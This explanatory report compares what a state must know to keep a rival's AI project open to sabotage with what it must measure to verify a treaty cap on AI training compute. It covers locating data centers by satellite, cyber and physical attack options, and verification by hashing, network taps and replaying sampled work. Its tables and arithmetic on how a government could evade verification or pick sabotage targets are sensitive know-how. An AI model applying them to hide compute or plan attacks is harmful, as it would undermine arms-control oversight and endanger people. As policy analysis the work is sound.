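# Information needed to keep a rival's AI open to attack, and information needed to confirm limits on AI compute

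## What are the two aims, and why does each need information about a rival's AI?

Strategists have proposed two broad ways for great powers to restrain each other's artificial intelligence (AI). In the first, each power keeps the ability to disable its rival's most dangerous AI projects and lets the rival know it. In the second, the powers agree to limit the computing power that anyone uses for AI, and each confirms that the others comply. Both require information about foreign data centers, whose owners may want to keep it secret. The information differs, so a government that has everything it needs for one approach may still lack much of what it needs for the other.

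### Chips, training and large sites

AI systems run on AI chips, processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Analysts often measure a stock of these chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s (a common chip from the American company Nvidia) that would compute at the same speed. Owners install the chips by the thousand in data centers, which supply power, cooling and fast links between chips. The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers* by the research group Epoch AI.

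Training an AI model means running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, until it performs well. A frontier developer may use thousands of chips for months to do this. Inference means using the trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. The same chips can do both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, which serves around a billion users, divided its computing in 2025 roughly evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Someone who counts OpenAI's chips can therefore learn what the company could train, but little about what it is training.

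The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. (FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) Epoch AI estimates that the largest publicly known run, which trained Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. An H100 chip has a theoretical peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps half of that in practice. At the lower rate, 100,000 H100s would finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about four months, while 1,000 would need more than thirty years.

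That arithmetic is the main reason frontier AI has depended on large sites. Chips also exchange intermediate results throughout training, which favors packing them close together, although methods that need less communication are improving. The sites are hard to overlook. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and the developer Anthropic uses. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The rivals are far from equal, at least when single sites are compared. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the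 world's largest by that measure, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Keeping a rival's project open to sabotage

The fullest statement of the first aim is *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. They argue that if only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, it might develop weapons that overcome even nuclear deterrence. Any superpower that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would therefore threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

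They arrange the possible interventions on an escalation ladder, a Cold War term for a graded series of hostile steps. Espionage is the lowest rung, since a state must first learn what it could target. The next rungs are covert operations that degrade a training run, then open cyberattacks, with physical attacks on data centers near the top. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of how governments might manage advanced AI, also lists poisoning a rival's models and destroying its chip supply chains. In this scenario, the threat alone might be enough, because states would police themselves to avoid provoking an attack.

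MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on preemption. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that a state disrupts a project when it perceives an imminent threat, much as the United States has acted against Iran's nuclear program. This implies, though the paper does not put it this way, that MAIM depends more on intelligence about the other side than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear strike is obvious, but an AI project close to becoming dangerous may look from outside like any other busy data center.

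MAIM is particularly meant to deter an intelligence recursion, which is AI research done entirely by AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that it could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close. They also think such a project would be easy to damage. Frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and most laboratories have weak security.

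*Superintelligence Strategy* adds several measures to keep the standoff stable. Rivals would tell each other how they would respond to particular activities. They would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians, and would avoid fortifying them in ways the other side could see as a drastic escalation. They would also make the sites more transparent, through checks on where chips are and through AI-assisted inspections. The minimal version of MAIM needs no new treaty, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, but the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

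Even the minimal version needs information. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability requires that "each side has sufficient visibility and sabotage capability". Whether states can see enough is disputed, and doubt that they can is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*.

### Limiting compute by agreement

Advocates of the second aim want a compute cap, an agreed limit on the computing power used for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a detailed draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could end in human extinction. The treaty would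 forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

These are low limits. Grok 4's training run used about 500 times as much compute as the draft would allow, and 1,000 H100s running at half their rated speed could reach that limit in a little over three weeks. Other proposals set the limit as high as 10²⁷ FLOP, and some limit a cluster's speed as well as the total compute for a run.

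A cap needs information about whether rivals are complying. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, since limiting it alone could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they reject voluntary reporting. Under their draft, governments would track down existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and monitor how operators use them. The draft also protects the right of the two leading powers to check on each other independently.

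The draft treats training and inference differently, which adds to what an inspector must find out. It is meant to let people keep using existing AI models, so a large number of working chips does not prove a violation, and the inspector must also establish what the chips are doing. A state that only wants to be able to switch the chips off could, in principle, manage with less information.

### A claim that something exists and a claim that nothing does

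Strike-readiness is a state's standing ability to disable a rival's dangerous AI project if it decides to. To have this ability, the state must know the location of at least one site the project depends on and be able to reach it.

A cap rests on the claim that each training run's total FLOP, anywhere, is at or below the limit. In other words, no run above the limit exists.

Good imagery of a site, matched with purchase records or an informant's account, can establish that a rival has an AI project there, even if the government knows nothing about the rest of the country. Confirming that the rival is keeping to a cap on AI compute is different, because a government could inspect a hundred data centers, find them all compliant, and still not know whether there is another. Finding a single violation, however, would be enough to show that the rival is not keeping to the cap.

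Baker and colleagues argue that to confirm a country's large-scale computing follows the rules, a verifier must establish that the declared uses comply and that there are no undeclared uses. The first requires that the operator really ran what it reported and that what it ran satisfies the rules. The second requires that known data centers did no unreported work and that there are no hidden data centers or scattered stores of chips large enough to matter. If all four conditions hold, the country is complying. A cheat needs to violate only one, and a rational cheat will pick whichever the verifier is worst at checking, so the whole system is about as reliable as its weakest check.

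They also say a verifier could skip or simplify some of this work if it cared only about narrower claims, such as positive ones about how an operator used its chips. They have in mind an operator that wants to prove something about itself, not an air force choosing targets, so extending the point to strike-readiness is an inference. But in both cases there is less work because nobody has to search everywhere else.

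Confirming a cap on AI compute requires a search for hidden chips anywhere they could be kept. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A thousand H100s, enough to break the 10²⁴ limit within a month, would be roughly one chip in 20,000. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the search successful only "when no facility that exceeds the threshold is unknown". They judge it the part of verification most likely to fail as limits are lowered, because small facilities look like ordinary buildings. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines one unusual hiding place and the wider problem of "dark compute", meaning facilities that a state has not declared.

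In practice the contrast is less sharp than the logic suggests. A military planner who wants to be sure that an attack would end a project, not just interrupt it, must also believe that no second site is ready to take over. That is also a negative claim, though a smaller one. And a verifier may settle for less than proof; Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level one might accept. Still, the planner's negative claim covers only one project and its backups, while the verifier's covers every cluster above the limit, including any belonging to people nobody yet suspects.

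### Why the two belong together

Some people support both aims. Hendrycks and Khoja write that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and then "mature into a system of international verification". They doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a way to detect and stop a breach, and they think the pressure of deterrence would give states a reason to develop one. Among supporters of verification, Abecassis has argued against MAIM, but the treaty he helped draft allows coalition members to disrupt a superintelligence project if milder measures fail. Baker and colleagues also include cyberattacks and physical attacks among the possible responses to a serious violation.

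If the information needed to attack a rival's AI project is most of what is needed to verify a cap on compute, states could move gradually from deterrence to agreement. If it is only a small part, they would have to get the rest from governments that know they are potential targets. Neither literature compares the two kinds of information, so a comparison has to rest largely on inference from what each aim requires.

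The completeness, accuracy and timeliness of the information all matter. Completeness is how much of a rival's computing a state must know about. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading American developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a government that watched only them would miss most of it. Errors can be false alarms or missed violations, and their consequences depend on what a government does next. Under a compute cap, a false alarm might lead to a request for an inspection, while under MAIM it might lead to an attack on a harmless data center. Timeliness is how soon the information must arrive to be useful, whether before a project becomes dangerous or in time for a regular compliance review.

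The last is the holder, the party that has the information. A satellite operator can photograph a cooling plant without asking anyone, but private companies hold the records of what the chips inside have computed. Often more than one company holds them, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

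## What must a state know to be able to disable a rival's AI project?

To disable a rival's AI project, a state has to know where the project's computing is, which sites do the work it fears, how hard those sites are to damage, and how quickly the project could recover. Outsiders can learn a lot about where sites are from commercial satellite images, but without a source inside the company, they will struggle to find out what a site is for or how its owner would carry on without it.

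### Where the computing is

Epoch AI keeps a public dataset of frontier data centers, and its *Methodology* describes how analysts find each site and estimate its size. The first lead is often a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an older database. The analysts then search the area in satellite images, some of which are free. For instance, they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, noticed a large area of newly cleared land there, and recognized the buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana.

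A data center can look like a warehouse from above, so analysts check for several features together. AI chips give off a lot of heat, and the equipment that cools them usually stands around the building or on its roof. Backup generators sit in rows beside the building, and nearly every site has an electrical substation close by. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts can generally pick out the main features of a large site in images with pixels 50 centimeters across.

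Cooling equipment also indicates how much computing a site does, because chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI's analysts estimate the capacity of one cooling unit from its type, size and fans, multiply by the number of units, and scale the result down to allow for heat from other equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. The analysts use such power estimates to work out how many chips a site could run. If they do not know which chips it has, they assume the kind its owner was buying about three months earlier.

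Permits provide some information that images don't, including future plans. American data centers normally need air quality permits because their diesel backup generators pollute, and the permit documents list the number of generators and the power of each. Some applications also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. But plans change, and at the largest sites the generators often cover only part of the peak load, so the analysts compare several sources where they can. For the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, they had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147.

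Epoch AI expects an estimate of a site's power supply for computing to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Some errors are larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Such errors hardly matter to a government that only wants to locate a rival's largest sites, but they would matter to one checking a limit on chips.

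Missing sites are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the dataset covered 13 large American sites at launch. By December 3, 2026, it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The analysts leave out some of the rest deliberately, because they concentrate on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. But they also expect to overlook many sites below 100 megawatts, which can still be significant. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per H100, including its share of the surrounding equipment, 100 megawatts would run about 65,000 H100s, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in around six months. Large buildings can also be hard to assess. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of the company's AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside.

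A Chinese analyst can probably learn more about American data centers from public sources than an American analyst can learn about Chinese ones. Most sites in the dataset are American, many American local governments put permits online, and American substations usually stand in the open, whereas Chinese ones often sit inside a building. Governments have their own spy satellites, which may close part of the gap. They would still need to check sites themselves, because company announcements are unreliable. The Federation of American Scientists compared announcements with satellite images for a data center in the United Arab Emirates and for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and found inconsistencies between them.

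### Which site does the threatening work

An analyst can learn very little from overhead images about what a data center is computing, because the same chips can train models and serve customers. Epoch AI's analysts often cannot tell which company is using a site, because cloud providers and the developers who rent from them tend to keep the terms secret. A state that relied on images alone might destroy a huge data center that was running a chatbot service, while the project it feared continued elsewhere.

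An intelligence recursion, which MAIM is chiefly meant to deter, may be especially hard to identify. Running AI researchers is inference, just as answering customers' questions is, so a site doing automated research might draw power and shed heat much as a commercial one does. (This is inferred from how the chips work; neither MAIM's supporters nor its critics discuss it.) Diplomats face a similar difficulty. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector monitoring one would have to intrude on the other and on a country's economic secrets.

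Hendrycks and Khoja expect espionage, which does not require the rival's permission, to work against most laboratories. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, partly agrees. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney writes that the United States probably lacks the security to stop China from following technical work inside American projects, but that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than tracking its development. An earlier article by Wildeford and Delaney, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, makes the same point about weapons, warning that a rival might watch AI development in the open and still misjudge how dangerous the resulting system is.

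Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research organization that advises the US government, has a more basic doubt. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields. If so, there may never be one project, let alone one building, that a rival could identify as the threat. This is a problem for deterrence as well as for targeting. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty the previous section described, lists conditions for successful deterrence, including that the deterring state can monitor its red line, the point at which it has threatened to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research is a usable red line and that governments can refine it by talking to each other. That would tell a rival what to avoid, but the deterring state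 would still need to find out whether and where such research was happening.

### How hard the site is to damage

Proponents of MAIM argue that a state could not realistically protect a frontier project by burying it. They estimate that underground construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If an ordinary site takes nearly two years, a buried one might take six to ten. The cost is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that an ordinary data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware. Servers and networking account for $26 billion of that and would presumably cost about the same underground, so only the other $12 billion, for the building, land and utilities, would rise. A total in the hundreds of billions therefore implies either several gigawatts of capacity or a very large added cost for building underground.

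The stronger argument against moving chips underground may be the time it takes. A government that buried its best chips would fall behind while it dug, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, and its rivals would take the digging as evidence of hostile intent, which would give them better grounds for harsher measures. This reasoning is most persuasive if the race is short, because a government that expected it to last ten years could accept the delay.

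Ordinary data centers are vulnerable to attack. X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) reports that Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, and that a third commercial site, in Bahrain, was also hit. A doctoral researcher at Georgia Tech argues that recent attacks are forcing countries to recognize data centers as targets of war, even when they do not directly support military operations. But disabling a project spread across the territory of a nuclear-armed great power is harder than hitting three commercial sites in small Gulf states.

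In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr has since restated this objection to MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, point to the size of frontier sites and to chip supply chains so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years.

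The two sides seem to be counting different things. Mazarr does not break down the "hundreds", but a country's whole AI industry includes power plants, chip factories, laboratories and many data centers. One developer's most advanced project may depend on only a handful of very large sites. An attacker that wanted to stop only that project would need a much shorter list of targets, provided it knew which sites the project used. The RAND objection is strongest when the attacker doesn't know this, because it would then have to hit everything that might be involved.

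Wildeford and Delaney question whether AI computing will stay so concentrated. A determined government could move military AI work to underground or other defensible sites, and better distributed training, which spreads one training run across several places, would leave fewer decisive targets. But in the later review, Delaney argues that computing is very centralized now, and that even a successful defense would take time and money from the United States while China caught up.

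"Hardness" also depends on the form of attack. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, observes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that protecting a data center from a missile is very different from protecting software from a hacker, or an employee from assassination or corruption. A defender who leaves some of these weaknesses uncovered may gain little from protecting the others, because the attacker can choose among them. An attacker therefore needs reliable knowledge of only one gap in a rival's defenses, and some confidence that the gap matters to the project as a whole.

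### Whether damage would stop the project or delay it

Many plans could fail on that last point. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer could rebuild a destroyed data center or move its training to another one. Developers that already rent from several cloud companies might not find this very difficult. A model's weights are files that are easy to copy, so the results of earlier training could survive the loss of the chips. To predict how long an attack would hold a project back, a state would need to know how many suitable chips the developer could get elsewhere and how soon it could have them working together. That information is in contracts and contingency plans, so satellite images would not reveal it.

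Delaying a rival's project might be enough. Delaney, assessing whether China would sabotage American AI, counts sabotage as successful if it causes a delay of at least six months. Wildeford and Delaney describe China as about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025, so a delay of that length would have roughly erased the American lead if Chinese work had continued. Delaney puts the chance that China would inflict such a delay at about 60% if it already expected to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence. Delaney puts the whole MAIM scenario at about 25%, after allowing for doubts about whether China would expect this and whether the United States would back down. These are one researcher's personal estimates, but they are less dismissive than the title of the earlier article.

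Rehman and colleagues argue that threatening to destroy a state's AI project gives the state little reason to stop, since it would lose the project either way. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage would be useful even against a rival that refused to stop. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and might choose less alarming methods to avoid the worst attacks. On this view, a state needs to know less because it does not have to be sure of ending the project. It still needs to know roughly how much delay it could cause in order to judge whether the delay would be worth the risk of war.

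### Network access instead of coordinates

A state planning a physical strike needs to know where the site is and how well it is protected. Buildings do not move, so this information can stay useful for years. Cyber sabotage depends on continuing access to the project's networks. The state can lose that access overnight if the operator replaces equipment or updates software, even if nobody noticed the intrusion. To keep the option open, it has to keep checking that its access still works, and each check carries some risk of discovery. It must also understand the project's systems well enough to predict what a disruption would do, which matters much more for cyber sabotage than knowing the site's location.

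The same access would help reveal what the chips are doing, which satellite images can't show. A state inside a developer's network might learn which site is running an important experiment and be able to interrupt it. With only satellite images, it might be able to hit every large building in a region without knowing which mattered. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments need little encouragement to seek such access, since their intelligence and cyber agencies are already tasked with spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it.

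Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would cost the attacker very little, so even a small chance of success might tempt a government to try. But Wildeford and Delaney doubt that cyberattacks alone could stop a project. Delaney suggests that a state might do some damage merely by claiming to have tampered with a rival's model, because the rival could then hesitate to trust the model with sensitive military work. The state would need almost no access to the model to make this bluff, but the rival would have to think such access was plausible.

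An attacker also has to judge how the victim would respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and they conclude that such threats might deter sabotage altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja cite similar American warnings to support using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. They argue that rivals have left the American power grid alone even though nobody has defined which attacks would bring retaliation, so deterrence can work without precise red lines. But if a vague nuclear threat can protect a power grid, it might protect a data center too. Hendrycks and Khoja are more convincing when they argue that the threat of sabotage can deter even if the victim could never prove who carried it out.

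### Checking that a rival is staying vulnerable

MAIM is meant to be a stable standoff. For that, each state needs a good list of the other's targets and must be able to see that the other is not burying its data centers, scattering them or building enough spares to survive an attack. A comment defending MAIM, posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, proposes that states could agree to keep their computing centralized and to disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is being used for.

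Some of this is visible from outside. Epoch AI's analysts already follow construction from the first clearing of land to the finished roof, and a large excavation would probably be visible too. Small sites are harder to spot because, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, they may occupy existing buildings in cities and lack the distinctive features of a large campus. Sites that a government deliberately hides are harder still. Spare capacity is perhaps the hardest to interpret, since a company might build a second large campus as a wartime backup, to meet growing demand, or for both reasons.

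Cybersecurity raises a similar problem. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should oppose the strictest level of cybersecurity for AI developers. Looser security would let rivals see more and give them an alternative to missiles if they decided to act. But developers have good reasons to keep criminals out, and it is hard to see how they could do so while remaining open to a skilled foreign intelligence service. An observer who saw a developer improve its security would not know whether it meant to frustrate a rival government or to prevent the theft of its models.

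RAND's critics of MAIM would rather not preserve this vulnerability. Mazarr proposes hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of the American AI system. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor greater resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilized the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. They want attacks to fail, so that nobody has much reason to launch one. Mazarr also wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI. If China followed the same advice, it would hide more of its computing, and the United States would learn less. Mazarr would offset some of the resulting suspicion with formal promises not to attack and openness about American policy. Hendrycks and Khoja think a race between hardened, opaque AI projects would lead to panic.

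Under MAIM, a state also has to convince its rival that it knows enough to carry out its threat. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than the actual rate of progress, and the same should apply to their beliefs about what the other side can see. A state can fairly easily show that it knows where a rival's data center is. It loses little by publishing images of the building, because the rival can't quickly move it. Public datasets such as Epoch AI's may even help, because each side can see what the other could have found. Access to a rival's networks is harder to prove, because a state that revealed it would probably lose it within days. The state may therefore have to rely on its rival believing in an ability that it cannot safely demonstrate.

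Each state also has some interest in its rival being well informed. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could push governments to escalate early or by mistake. A state could reduce that danger by showing its rival which of its own data centers only serve customers, but this would help the rival work out which of the others to attack.

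## What must be measured to confirm that AI training stays under a compute cap?

To confirm that a rival is keeping to a compute cap, a state needs to know how much work the rival's chips did, and often what kind of work it was, whereas it can plan sabotage with a list of buildings and some idea of what each is for. What it must measure to confirm compliance depends on whether the agreement limits the size of each training run, the stock of chips, or the share of computing that goes to AI research.

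### What the agreement limits

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues limits each training run to 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². They estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and that OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using both models, but the treaty would prohibit new training runs of that size. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and the parties could change the limit later.

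To enforce a limit on training runs, an inspector has to connect operations to a particular run, not just total them for a whole data center. A site with 100,000 H100s working at half their rated speed performs 10²⁴ operations every five and a half hours, and could do so without training anything. The agreement must also define where a run begins and ends, or a developer could train one model in stages and report each stage as a separate run.

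To check a cap on chips, an inspector only needs to know how many there are and how fast they are. The draft treaty uses such a cap for small clusters, allowing up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. At half speed, these would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only about two weeks to perform 10²², so the cap does not prevent a small run that should have had approval. At large sites, a cap low enough to rule out large training runs would also rule out a lot of ordinary use because, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes, most chips that run AI models can also train them.

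A third kind of cap limits the share of computing that a company uses for AI research. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) gives 10% as an example. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a conditional version. If automated AI research passed certain danger thresholds, companies would have incentives to move computing and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing new applications. To check this kind of cap, an inspector would need to know the purpose of each job as well as its size. A percentage cap also doesn't limit the absolute amount, so a company that doubled its total computing could double its research computing too.

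### Why a fixed limit weakens

Better algorithms and training data let developers get a more capable model from the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues therefore expect that by the time an agreement took effect, a model trained at their limit would be more capable than today's models of that size, perhaps much more.

Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a training run at a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP now, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used. To keep the cap from allowing more capable models, the parties would have to lower it to about 10²³ FLOP. A hundred H100s could do that much computing in less than a month, so inspectors would have to find and watch much smaller clusters.

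Scher and colleagues would slow this process by restricting research on better algorithms. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a given capability indefinitely, since manufacturers also keep making more and faster chips. They think verification could instead give governments time to understand the newest models and prepare defenses before similar ones spread. Lifland worries that if an agreement delays training runs but not software research, unused improvements will pile up. Developers could apply them all at once when training resumed, or spies could steal them in the meantime.

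A limit on training compute also does not cover improvements made after training. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that developers increasingly get better results by using more compute when a model answers, or by adding software that lets it work as an agent, neither of which counts toward the size of the training run.

### Counting the operations

The amount of computing a group of chips has done is the product of four quantities:

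total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could theoretically perform each second, and utilization is the fraction of that speed it achieves. If 1,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run at 50% utilization for two million seconds (about 23 days), they perform 1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 2,000,000 = 10²⁴ FLOP.

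Because the terms multiply, a 20% error in any one of them, such as the chip count, produces a 20% error in the total. If there are 1.4 times as many chips as the inspector thinks, and they achieve 1.5 times the assumed utilization, the true total is 2.1 times the estimate. Honest errors often partly cancel, but a cheating government will try to make every error lower the estimate.

Inspectors on site can measure three of the terms fairly well. They can count the chips and measure running time with electricity meters attached to the servers. For peak speed, they can start from the manufacturer's figures. Baker and colleagues warn that a manufacturer might collude with its government, and suggest comparing the chips with known ones or taking some apart. Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so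 an inspector who assumed the wrong format could be off by a factor of two.

Utilization is much harder to measure. Baker and colleagues report that it varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. At 1%, the 1,000 chips in the example would perform 2 × 10²² operations in 23 days, barely enough to need approval under the draft treaty. At 90%, they would perform 1.8 × 10²⁴, almost twice the treaty's limit for one run. An inspector could therefore know the exact number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, and still not know whether the operator had broken the limit.

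The measurement also depends on which operations are counted. Training software often discards intermediate results and recomputes them later, because fetching them from memory would take longer. A sensor on the chip would register both calculations, while a count based on the model's design would include only one.

### Four things to establish

Even a perfect count of the chips would not show what they were doing or whether there were others elsewhere. The table gives one way to cheat and one way to check for each of the four conditions that Baker and colleagues set for compliance.

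| What the inspector must establish | How a government or company could cheat | How the inspector might check |
|---|---|---|
| Operators report their computing accurately | Report customer service while training a model | Repeat a random sample of the reported work |
| The reported computing follows the rules | Report a run openly and hope nobody notices that it lacked approval | Test the reported models, data and code |
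| Declared sites do no unreported work | Run a secret job alongside the reported ones | Compare the reported work with readings from network taps and sensors |
| No covert site is large enough to matter | Keep chips in an unreported building | Follow chips from the factory and look for hidden sites |

A cheater could also split a forbidden run evenly between two sites, such as a declared one and a covert one, and stay just under the detection limit at each. To catch this, Baker and colleagues suggest making each check sensitive to violations half the size of the one that matters.

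Baker and colleagues designed their methods for computing jobs that occupy thousands of chips for several months. The draft treaty's limit is much lower. At a site with 100,000 H100s running at half speed, a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use less than 1% of a month's computing. Baker and colleagues expect that a small violation could fall within the margin of error of power sensors. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would be far easier to check at the same site, because a run that size would use more than three-quarters of the month's computing.

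### Accounting for the chips at a declared site

Usage accounting compares the work that chips at a declared site could have done with the work their operator reports. It starts with the operator's records, which for a training run would include the code, the data and checkpoints (copies of the model's weights saved during training). For inference, they would include the model, the prompts and the answers.

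The operator has to commit to these records before it knows which ones the inspector will examine. It can do this by giving the inspector a hash of each record, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash, but changing even one character of the file would produce a different hash, so the operator cannot rewrite a record later without detection. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a version for data centers that run language models. An optical splitter copies every response as it leaves the building, and the inspector's own computer calculates the hash, so the operator has no chance to substitute a different response. The operator may object to a foreign computer reading everything it sends out.

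A hash shows that a record has not changed, but the record could have been false from the start. To check whether it is true, the inspector can install network taps, devices that copy some of the data passing between chips or servers. Baker and colleagues would ideally tap each chip. But the links between chips can carry around a terabyte a second and often use proprietary designs, so they would be very hard to tap. Links between servers are slower and easier to tap, but reveal less. Either kind of tap would fill a one-terabyte drive within about ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. If the data were encrypted, the operator would have to share the key. Nobody has yet worked out how to show from such data that a cluster ran the program its operator reported and nothing else.

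The inspector can also repeat some of the reported work on trusted chips and compare the results. This can mean rerunning a random sample of inference prompts, or starting from one training checkpoint and checking whether the reported code and data produce the next. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If 1% are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of finding one, whether the site has ten thousand records or ten billion.

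A careful cheat would try to falsify very few records. They might join the first half of one training run to the second half of another and present them as a single run. Only the join would be false, so a random sample would almost certainly miss it. To catch this, Baker and colleagues recommend testing every part of the run with quick tests that use little compute. They also discuss ways to detect invented training records. For instance, the inspector can require the operator to use the data in a random order, then check that each checkpoint shows signs of having memorized the most recent data. Researchers have tested these methods only a little. Random ordering also doesn't work when a model produces its own training data as it learns, as happens in some reinforcement learning.

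Even an honest operator's results may not match exactly, because chips introduce small random differences. Baker and colleagues think operators could control these differences with little overhead for inference. For training, the inspector may have to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

Repeating work can show that the reported jobs took place, but not that they were the only ones. For that the inspector needs to know how busy the chips were, and can measure it with sensors that the operator's software does not control. One method described by Baker and colleagues assumes that the operator ran its reported jobs efficiently and calculates how many chip-hours they should have taken:

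chip-hours accounted for = reported operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilization)

The 1,000 H100s in the earlier example provide about 556,000 chip-hours in 23 days. If the operator reports 4 × 10²³ operations, that work should have taken about 222,000 chip-hours at 50% utilization. The remaining 333,000 or so would have been enough for another 6 × 10²³ operations, which could all belong to a secret run. But if the operator's software was poor and reached only 20% utilization, the reported work would have used all 556,000 hours. The inspector would see the same figures in both cases. Baker and colleagues propose helping honest operators become more efficient, possibly with compensation, so that fewer of them appear to be cheating.

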